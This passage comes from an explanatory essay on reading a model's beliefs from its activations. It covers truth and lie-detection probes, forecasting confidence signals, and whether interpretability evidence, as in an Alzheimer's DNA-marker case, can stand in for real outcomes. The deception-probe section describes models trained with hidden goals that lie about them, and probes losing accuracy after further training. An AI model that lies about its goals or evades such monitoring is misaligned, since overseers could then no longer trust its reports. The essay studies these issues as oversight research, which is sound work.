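To look for beliefs directly, researchers can train a probe on statements whose truth they know:

1. They collect true and false statements, such as comparisons of two numbers.
2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer after the last word. This gives a list *h* of several thousand numbers.
3. They find weights *w* and a constant *b* for which 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
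4. They test the probe on other statements of known truth.
5. They apply it to a statement whose truth nobody knows.

The probe doesn't change the model. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations, like the directions that represented chess concepts in AlphaZero. The probe will produce a number for both "these two states will be at war within five years" and "51 is larger than 13", but the researchers can check only the second.

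### Looking for a consistent direction

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without any known answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the same rule as the negation check for forecasts. Researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". If the probe gives these versions the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimises

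[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises contradictions, and the second penalises a probe that answers 50% to everything. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, two values of 0.5 give 0.25, and two values of 0.9 give 1.45. The researchers also subtract each group's average activations from the "Yes" and "No" examples, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

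Truth satisfies this rule, but so does any other property that one answer has and its opposite lacks. That is why a remark about someone's opinion could make the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested go wrong. The rule also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to settle this, which isn't possible when none of the claims can be checked.

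They also tested unbalanced training examples, which are realistic because most claims a good model makes are true and most commands people run on a computer are safe. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe commands, no method that trained on them exceeded an AUC of 0.75 at distinguishing safe commands from malicious ones. The imbalance didn't affect the probe trained on number comparisons, because it didn't use those examples.

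The results on maths were less predictable. Training the unsupervised probes only on correct solutions made them significantly worse, but training them only on incorrect ones did not. So someone who doesn't know what share of the claims is true can't tell in advance how well the method will work.

Canavan and colleagues found that the methods were about as confident about political opinions as about maths. Their test mixed solutions to maths problems with political value statements. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and all the political statements a score in the middle. The researchers measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. The ideal is 100%, and 50% means that the two kinds of statement had identical scores. Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths, but every method scored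 below 60% on this measure. If the two groups have the same average, 58% means that the scores for political statements varied 85% as much as those for maths.

A probe did better when the researchers trained it with correct answers and gave it a target of 0.5 for political statements. But training it this way requires knowing which questions have no answer. Unlike a value statement, a five-year forecast will eventually have an answer, so these results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

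### What a truth probe measures

A probe that passes its tests may still measure something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a model knows a secret digit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell an ally the true digit and a rival the false one.

In conversations with allies, the true digit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't learn which one to track. One such probe tracked the expected answer and had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning that it ranked the true digits almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, which shows that the model's activations did contain the true digit.

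The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing them. The prompt stated the digit, which is much easier to recover than a conclusion the model must work out. A more general problem appeared in another model in the study, where two probes were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. When the same conversations were with rivals, one probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986, so testing only on allies would not have shown which probe to trust.

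A probe trained to detect correct answers may also track whether the model judges those answers to be correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models questions about maths and films, then asked whether they believed their answers. Lu selected cases where a model confidently rejected a correct answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one. Simple probes trained on correctness in one subject and tested on the other tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected correct ones. The AUC for this reversed ranking was between 0.567 and 0.874 in all eight tests.

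These were unusual cases, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters. But the result matters for how people use probes. A probe for belief should follow the model's judgement, so using one to check whether a claim is true may mislead people whenever the model is confidently wrong.

### Detecting lies

Probes have become much better at detecting statements that a model believes are false. The probes in *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90% accuracy in the best case, but did no better than chance on the smallest models. Jayabahu cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception they had not been trained on.

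Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a lie. The lies mostly contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so a reader could identify them from the text. The team then tested the probes on models trained to have a hidden goal. Two models might deny having the same goal in the same words, one truthfully and the other not, so the text alone couldn't reveal the lie. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.997, although an earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

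This is strong evidence that a probe can detect something about a model that its answers don't show. But the researchers knew each model's goal because someone had trained it in, and the lies were about the model itself. Nobody can train in the right answer to a question about a future war, because nobody knows it yet. Under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, a lie can even be true, if the model mistakenly believes it is false.

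A probe with a high AUC can still work poorly in practice. In one of their comparisons, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If 100 of a model's 10,000 claims are lies, a probe with those error rates will catch 94 of them and flag 297 honest claims, so only about a quarter of flagged claims will be lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUC of 0.979 that caught 56.8% of the conversations with false statements at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. That probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while it processed transcripts from a different model, Gemini, so it couldn't measure what Gemini itself believed.

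Researchers disagree about how general these probes can become. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the instructions given to the model during the probe's training explained 70.6% of the differences in performance. It recommends choosing a probe for each kind of deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes the failures to narrow training data. After training on text in varied styles, Kumar's probes had an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that broader data helps, but moving to a new writing style is a much smaller change than moving to questions that nobody can answer yet.

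### Internal signals of confidence

A probe can also estimate how likely a model's forecast is to be right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. Some of the researchers work for Eternis, the company that makes the model. They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each answer would be correct, then compared the probe's probability with the model's stated confidence.

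| Test on 3,020 answers | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones | 0.758 | 0.756 |

When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The probe corrected much of this overconfidence but was no better than stated confidence at picking out which answers were right. A simpler method, such as lowering the model's stated confidence according to its past results, might have done as well. In a separate test on maths problems, Sarfati and colleagues found that adjusting a model's stated confidence gave slightly better calibration than a probe. With GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that the researchers had not trained for forecasting, the probe was better at picking out right answers, with an AUC of 0.783 compared with 0.691 for stated confidence.

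The researchers also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them (23%) the model's written reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those cases. A ministry that reads only the model's explanation could therefore miss a source that influenced the forecast, and the model's internals could help reveal it.

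All of these questions had already been resolved, so the study is a backtest. A stronger test would record a probe's readings on open questions and score them once the answers are known. Sarfati and colleagues did not do this, and published examples are hard to find, if any exist.

### The ceiling on what honesty can add

Even if researchers solve elicitation and the model always reports what it believes, its reports will be no more accurate than its beliefs.

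For yes-or-no claims, let *a* be the probability that the model's belief is right and *h* the probability that its report matches the belief. A report is right if it matches a right belief or fails to match a wrong one. If mismatches are equally likely in both cases,

probability that the report is right = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

| Beliefs right (*a*) | Reports right if *h* = 0.90 | If *h* = 0.99 | If *h* = 1 |
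|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the model's beliefs are right 70% of the time, raising *h* from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the accuracy of its reports only from 0.66 to 0.70. Even a perfectly honest model would miss the threshold of 0.80 in the earlier example. Making the beliefs more accurate would help more, since raising *a* from 0.70 to 0.80 with *h* still at 0.90 would increase the accuracy of the reports to 0.74.

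Honesty matters most when the model's beliefs are accurate. If they are right 99% of the time, the same improvement in *h* cuts the share of false reports from about 11% to 2%. Long-range forecasts are probably closer to the top of the table, but nobody knows *a* for them because measuring it requires outcomes that aren't available yet.

The formula also assumes that mismatches are equally likely whether the belief is right or wrong. Suppose *a* is 0.70 and 10% of reports don't match the model's beliefs. If all the mismatches fall on right beliefs, only 60% of the reports will be right. If they all fall on wrong beliefs, 80% will be right, and making the model honest would lower its accuracy to 70%. The second case could happen if the model defers to people on subjects where they know better. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so if a model lies only where errors do the most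 damage, detecting those lies would be worth far more than the table suggests.

### Validating a probe on claims people can check

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on claims they can check. Applying it to other claims assumes, as relying on a track record does, that the two groups are alike in whatever causes errors. For a probe, this means the direction it reads must represent the same thing in both groups. In statements people can check, the truth, the model's belief and what people accept nearly always agree, so a probe trained on those statements could be reading any of the three, as with the probe trained only on allies.

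The ministry would still need a track record if it used a probe to confirm that a forecast is honest. Without one, it would have to assume that the probe works on five-year forecasts and that the model's beliefs about such distant events are accurate.

Even small changes in the questions can make a probe less well calibrated. The probe for Eternis-Forecaster had a calibration error of 0.044 on its main test questions, but 0.140 on questions based on Al Jazeera's news coverage. It was still better than the model's stated confidence, which had an error of 0.178. Further training of the model can also make a probe unreliable. Jayabahu cites a study in which four models were trained further, with no attempt to evade the probes. Afterwards, the probes had an average AUC of 0.376 on new kinds of material, which is worse than guessing.

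The best available test uses cases where the possible explanations predict different results. The ministry could collect resolved questions on which most experts were wrong, and run the probe on a model that finished training before the answers were known. If the probe's readings were closer to the outcomes than the experts' forecasts, the probe would be reading more than accepted opinion. But like any clean backtest, this could cover only the months since the model's release, so it would not test the probe on five-year forecasts.

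## Whether evidence from internals can replace missing outcomes

*Mechanism evidence* is evidence about how a model reaches its answer, rather than whether the answer proved right. People can often collect it in weeks, so it would be valuable if it could replace outcomes that take years. Two companies recently used it to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in blood, much like the researchers in the blood protein example.

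### An Alzheimer's marker from inside a model

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a company that works on brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on a large collection of human DNA. The data included methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The company then added a classifier that combines the model's activations for many fragments and predicts whether a person has Alzheimer's. It trained the classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

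The classifier seemed accurate, but nobody knew which of thousands of possible signals it used. Prima Mente brought in Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes what they found.

Probes trained on the activations in the model's last layer predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well.

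A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. To find signals that nobody had specified, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a sum of features:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction in the model's activations, and each *f* measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active. There may be thousands of features, but the autoencoder sets nearly all the *f* values to zero for any one input, so only a few features describe each DNA fragment. Researchers then look at which fragments activate a feature and try to work out what it represents.

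Finally, the researchers estimated how much a small change in each feature would change the Alzheimer's prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. They had expected methylation to matter most.

Fragment length is a plausible signal. DNA in the blood usually comes in pieces of about 167 base pairs, the paired letters of the genetic code. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 of these base pairs wrap around a core of proteins, and another protein holds the other 20 or so in place. Tumours tend to release shorter fragments, so researchers already use length to look for cancer. Goodfire reports that Pleiades represents lengths along a U-shaped curve that bends differently around 167. But Goodfire's post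 describes the bend there as weakest in one passage and strongest in another, so this part of the evidence is hard to interpret.

### The test on 25 people

Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier. Its candidate inputs were seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478. The researchers redrew the training data at random 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that their selection method chose at least 90 times. Anyone with the right DNA data could calculate these 11 numbers without Pleiades.

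They tested the classifier on 25 people from the OPTIMA cohort, another group of patients and volunteers, and measured its performance by AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier). If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 possible pairs of one person with the disease and one without. An AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the person with the disease had the higher score in about 122 of those pairs.

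| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably does better than guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. But a test with an AUROC of 0.56 would be almost useless, while one with 0.95 would be excellent. Goodfire concludes that fragment length carries over to new patients better than methylation does, but if we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference of 0.23 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.55, so chance could explain it. Testing about 200 people, half of them with the disease, would narrow the interval for fragment length to about 0.72–0.84.

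Goodfire warns that fragment length may reflect the disease or a confounder, such as how staff collected the samples. For example, blood cells that break open in the tube release their own DNA, which changes the mix of lengths. If a clinic processed patients' blood later than volunteers' blood, a classifier could learn to detect the delay. Testing a second cohort reduces this risk, but 25 people are too few to rule it out. The patients had also already been diagnosed, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier can detect Alzheimer's ten years early.

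Other research on fragment length is mixed. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* mentions an earlier comparison that found notable differences between patients and healthy people, so the marker may be less new than Goodfire's title suggests. But *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* found almost the same median length in 35 patients (167 base pairs) and 35 controls (165). That finding is compatible with Goodfire's result, because Goodfire's classifier compares regions of the genome within each person, and those can differ even if the overall median doesn't.

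Both companies are reporting on their own work and would profit from its success. Goodfire says in its post that validation in larger cohorts is under way, and in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* it promises a publication. Neither company appears to have published results from a larger cohort yet.

Prima Mente also sponsors SANDBOX, a British study that aims to enrol 1,000 patients, according to MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025). It may not settle the question, because the Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* lists "epigenetic markers" among the things to measure but doesn't mention fragment length. One Scottish site was still preparing to start in September 2026, according to NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX*, and each patient there takes part for a year.

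### Four questions about a finding

A finding like this bears on four separate questions, and a good answer to one may be of little help in answering the next.

| Question | Evidence on fragment length so far | What would answer it better |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present in the model? | Probes can read it | Little more is needed |
| Does the model use it? | Nine features drive most of the prediction | Removing the information and measuring the loss of accuracy |
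| Does the pattern hold in the world? | One test on 25 people | Several hundred people from other hospitals |
| Does acting on it help anyone? | None | A trial in which chance decides who gets the result |

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions from the history of brain research. Activity in many parts of the visual system can show what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object. Similarly, a probe can read information that a model never uses.

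Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it, but the result can mislead them. A zebra finch stops singing at once when researchers briefly silence one part of its brain, but it recovers its song if they permanently destroy the same part. Neural networks can also partly compensate for a disabled component, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the component was unimportant. The findings also depend on the tool. Retraining a sparse autoencoder can produce different individual features, so Goodfire might not find the same nine again.

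Someone could understand the model completely and still not know whether the pattern holds in the world. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a model is a hypothesis about the model's subject, because the model may compute its answers in a way unrelated to the process that produced the data. They recommend testing the hypothesis with evidence that doesn't depend on the interpretability analysis or, if possible, on the model.

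The position paper reports no new experiments, but the Alzheimer's case supports its argument. If the clinic had processed patients' blood late, Pleiades would still represent fragment length and the classifier would still rely on it, just as they would if the disease had changed the fragments. Researchers would be about equally likely to find the length features in either case, so finding them can't help anyone decide between the two explanations.

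Researchers have only recently begun to study the separate question of whether acting on a marker helps patients, even for the much better established blood tests that measure proteins. In a study of 1,310 Swedish patients, primary care doctors who saw the results of one such test changed about a third of their diagnoses and more than half of their care plans, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *ALZHEIMER'S BLOOD TEST COULD BRING HIGHLY ACCURATE DIAGNOSIS INTO EVERYDAY CLINICAL CARE* (2026). A British trial called ADAPT randomly assigns patients to get their results within three months or after a year. According to GB News' *UK launches groundbreaking trial of £100 blood test*, one of the trial's leaders said the aim was to show that the test "makes a difference to patients' onward management", not to confirm its accuracy. Fragment length would have to improve on these protein tests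 to be worth using.

### The case for substitution

Someone in favour of using internals could accept all of this and still object to waiting for outcomes, which are slow to arrive. Evidence about mechanisms can partly replace them in at least three ways.

Evidence from internals can expose a shortcut. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model could score well on holiday photographs, but anyone who saw what it relied on would know at once not to use it on underwater photographs. If the blood researchers found that their model was recognising which hospital had supplied each sample, they could stop relying on its predictions without following anyone for ten years. This would remove their reason for believing that the protein predicts the disease, but it wouldn't show that the claim was false.

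Internals might also show whether a new case resembles the ones people have tested. Suppose short fragments produced nearly all the high scores in a successful trial, but a new patient's high score comes from some other feature. The trial is then weak evidence about that patient. The foreign ministry could ask whether the model computes its five-year forecast of war the same way as the one-month forecasts on which it has a good record. A difference would be a useful warning, but a match would be less informative, since a method can work over short periods and fail over long ones, as with the epidemic forecasts.

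The third use is to raise the probability of a claim before anyone tests it. How much this helps depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### What a likelihood ratio of 3 changes

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Researchers then find a plausible mechanism for it inside the model, which happens three times as often for true claims as for false ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

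Evidence from internals can greatly improve the choice of what to test. Suppose a model supplies 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and researchers find a plausible mechanism for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. They then have 240 claims with a mechanism, 60 true and 180 false. If they can run 200 tests and pick claims at random from this group, they will test about 50 true claims, compared with about 20 if they pick from all 1,000.

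But 25% is far below the 80% needed to act in the running example, where acting on a false claim loses four times what acting on a true one gains. Mechanism evidence alone would need a likelihood ratio of 36 to raise the probability from 10% to 80%, and 171 to raise it to 95%. A probability of 25% is just above the 22% needed for a small first stage with reliable results, but that stage is itself a test of the claim.

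Mechanism evidence can still reduce the amount of testing needed. After one positive result from a study with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, a claim that started at 10% is 64% likely to be true, and one that started at 25% is 84% likely. Only the second passes the 80% threshold without more evidence. In this limited sense, evidence from internals can replace an outcome study. But the 84% is too high if the same error affects both the mechanism evidence and the study, for example because both used samples that one clinic processed late.

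### Genetic support for new drugs

The ratio of 3 is an assumption, since apparently no one has measured it for interpretability findings. Drug researchers have measured something comparable for human genetics. Some people inherit a variant that makes a gene more or less active. If those people get a disease more or less often than others, a drug that acts on the gene's protein may affect the disease too.

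Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease with the results of genetic studies. Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to approval. About 10% of all drugs that enter trials are eventually approved. If 7% have genetic support, as in the paper's full dataset, the success rates are roughly 23% with it and 9% without it. A likelihood ratio of 3 would have very close to the same effect. More than three-quarters of the supported drugs still fail, so developers have to test them in the same trials as any other drug.

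The figure of 2.6 also doesn't show how well genetics works for choosing drugs in advance, because researchers discovered most of the genetic support after companies had started developing the drugs. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic evidence did predict later successes for Mendelian conditions, which usually result from a change in a single gene.

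The quality of the outcome data matters even more than the choice of genetic data. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result with a ratio of 2.63. The ratio fell to 1.52 when they switched to both public genetic data and trial outcomes pooled from many public sources. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because the pooled data have a higher overall success rate, which leaves less room for a large ratio. With outcomes from a single, carefully curated public source, the ratio was 2.92.

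A good ratio among drugs already in trials also doesn't mean that most genetic leads are useful. Minikel and colleagues looked at 217 genes that large population studies had linked to type 2 diabetes before 2020. Only one of them was the target of an approved diabetes drug with no other kind of genetic support. Companies had already selected the drugs in the main analysis using many other criteria, such as whether a molecule could reach the target. Interpretability researchers who choose among thousands of signals don't have the benefit of that earlier selection.

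There is also reason to expect less from a model's internals than from genetics. A genetic variant changes how a gene works in living people, and who inherits it is largely random, so it resembles a natural experiment on the disease. A feature in Pleiades shows only what the model does, and examining it adds no patients to the 81 whose blood trained the classifier. Examining it may still teach people something, because nobody could have read the study's 30 billion DNA fragments unaided, but any bias in the blood samples can pass into the internals.

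### The debate about mechanisms in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have argued for years about how much weight to give mechanisms, meaning processes in the body rather than in a model. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what is now called the *Russo–Williamson thesis*, that establishing a cause requires evidence of a mechanism as well as a correlation. The motivation, according to *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, is that two things can be correlated through chance, confounding or a biased choice of patients, and knowing how one produces the other helps to exclude those explanations. Supporters of the thesis therefore object to rankings of medical evidence that put randomised trials near the top and studies of mechanisms near the bottom.

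Miriam Solomon defends the low ranking. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* reports her point that countless treatments have made scientific sense, and even worked in animals, but failed in people. One theory held that oestrogens would reduce deaths from heart disease by lowering blood fats, but the prediction was false. Even a correct account of one mechanism can't rule out others that counteract it, as the heartbeat drugs showed.

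Another criticism is that nobody can separate the two kinds of evidence. *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading* gives the example of a trial of folic acid, which helps prevent defects of the neural tube, the part of an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The tube closes by about the 28th day of pregnancy, so the researchers had women start taking the vitamin before they conceived. If the women had started at their first antenatal visit, the trial would have found no benefit, however many took part. The researchers needed to understand the mechanism to design a trial that could detect the effect.

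None of these positions supports replacing outcomes with mechanisms. Russo and Williamson ask for mechanisms in addition to correlations. The folic acid example suggests that internals are better used to help people design a check. If Pleiades relies on short fragments from particular regions, researchers know what to measure and how carefully to handle the blood.

In medicine, the closest thing to replacing missing outcomes with other evidence is probably the classification of chemicals that cause cancer. In 1994 the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise equipment, in its highest category, although studies of cancer rates in exposed workers had given only limited evidence. The agency relied partly on findings that the gas damages DNA and that exposed workers had damaged chromosomes. It also had strong evidence from animals. A model's internals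 alone provide neither observations of people nor evidence from animals.

### Outcomes that would show whether internals predict truth

Researchers could measure the likelihood ratio for internals directly:

1. They collect many claims from a model, along with its stated confidence in each.
2. Before anyone knows the outcomes, interpretability researchers rate the evidence inside the model for each claim, using a fixed rule.
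3. Other people check the claims without seeing the ratings.
4. The researchers compare how often high-rated and low-rated claims prove true at the same level of stated confidence.

In the example with 1,000 claims, 25% of those with a plausible mechanism were true, compared with about 5% of the others. Detecting that difference would take about 50 claims of each kind, by the trial formula given earlier. If the rates were 15% and 10%, it would take about 680 of each.

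The comparison with stated confidence matters because internals are worth examining only if they add something to evidence that is easier to get. Randomly splitting a testing budget between two teams would also help, with one choosing claims from the internals and the other using only the model's answers and published research. The Alzheimer's study had no second team, and researchers who knew that fragment length helps detect cancer might have tried it for Alzheimer's without examining the model's internals.

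For drug targets, much of the outcome data already exists. Kostiuk and colleagues' software accepts any evidence that links a target to a disease, so researchers could use it to score targets suggested by a model's internals. They would have to use trials that finished after the model's training, because earlier results may have been in the training data.

For the blood marker, the next step is to keep the 11-number classifier unchanged and test it on several hundred new people, with staff handling all the samples the same way. Testing it on blood frozen years before a diagnosis would show whether it can predict the disease in addition to detecting it.

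Good results on claims that people can check quickly would not show that ratings of internals work for five-year forecasts, just as a good short-range track record does not show that a model's five-year forecasts are accurate. The most useful data would come from many long-range forecasts by models with equally good short-range records. Researchers would rate the internals now, seal the ratings and score the forecasts when they resolve. If the forecasts with better ratings turned out to be more accurate, the internals would have provided information that the short-range records did not. Later users could then rely on such ratings for similar forecasts without waiting, but the first test would take the full five years.
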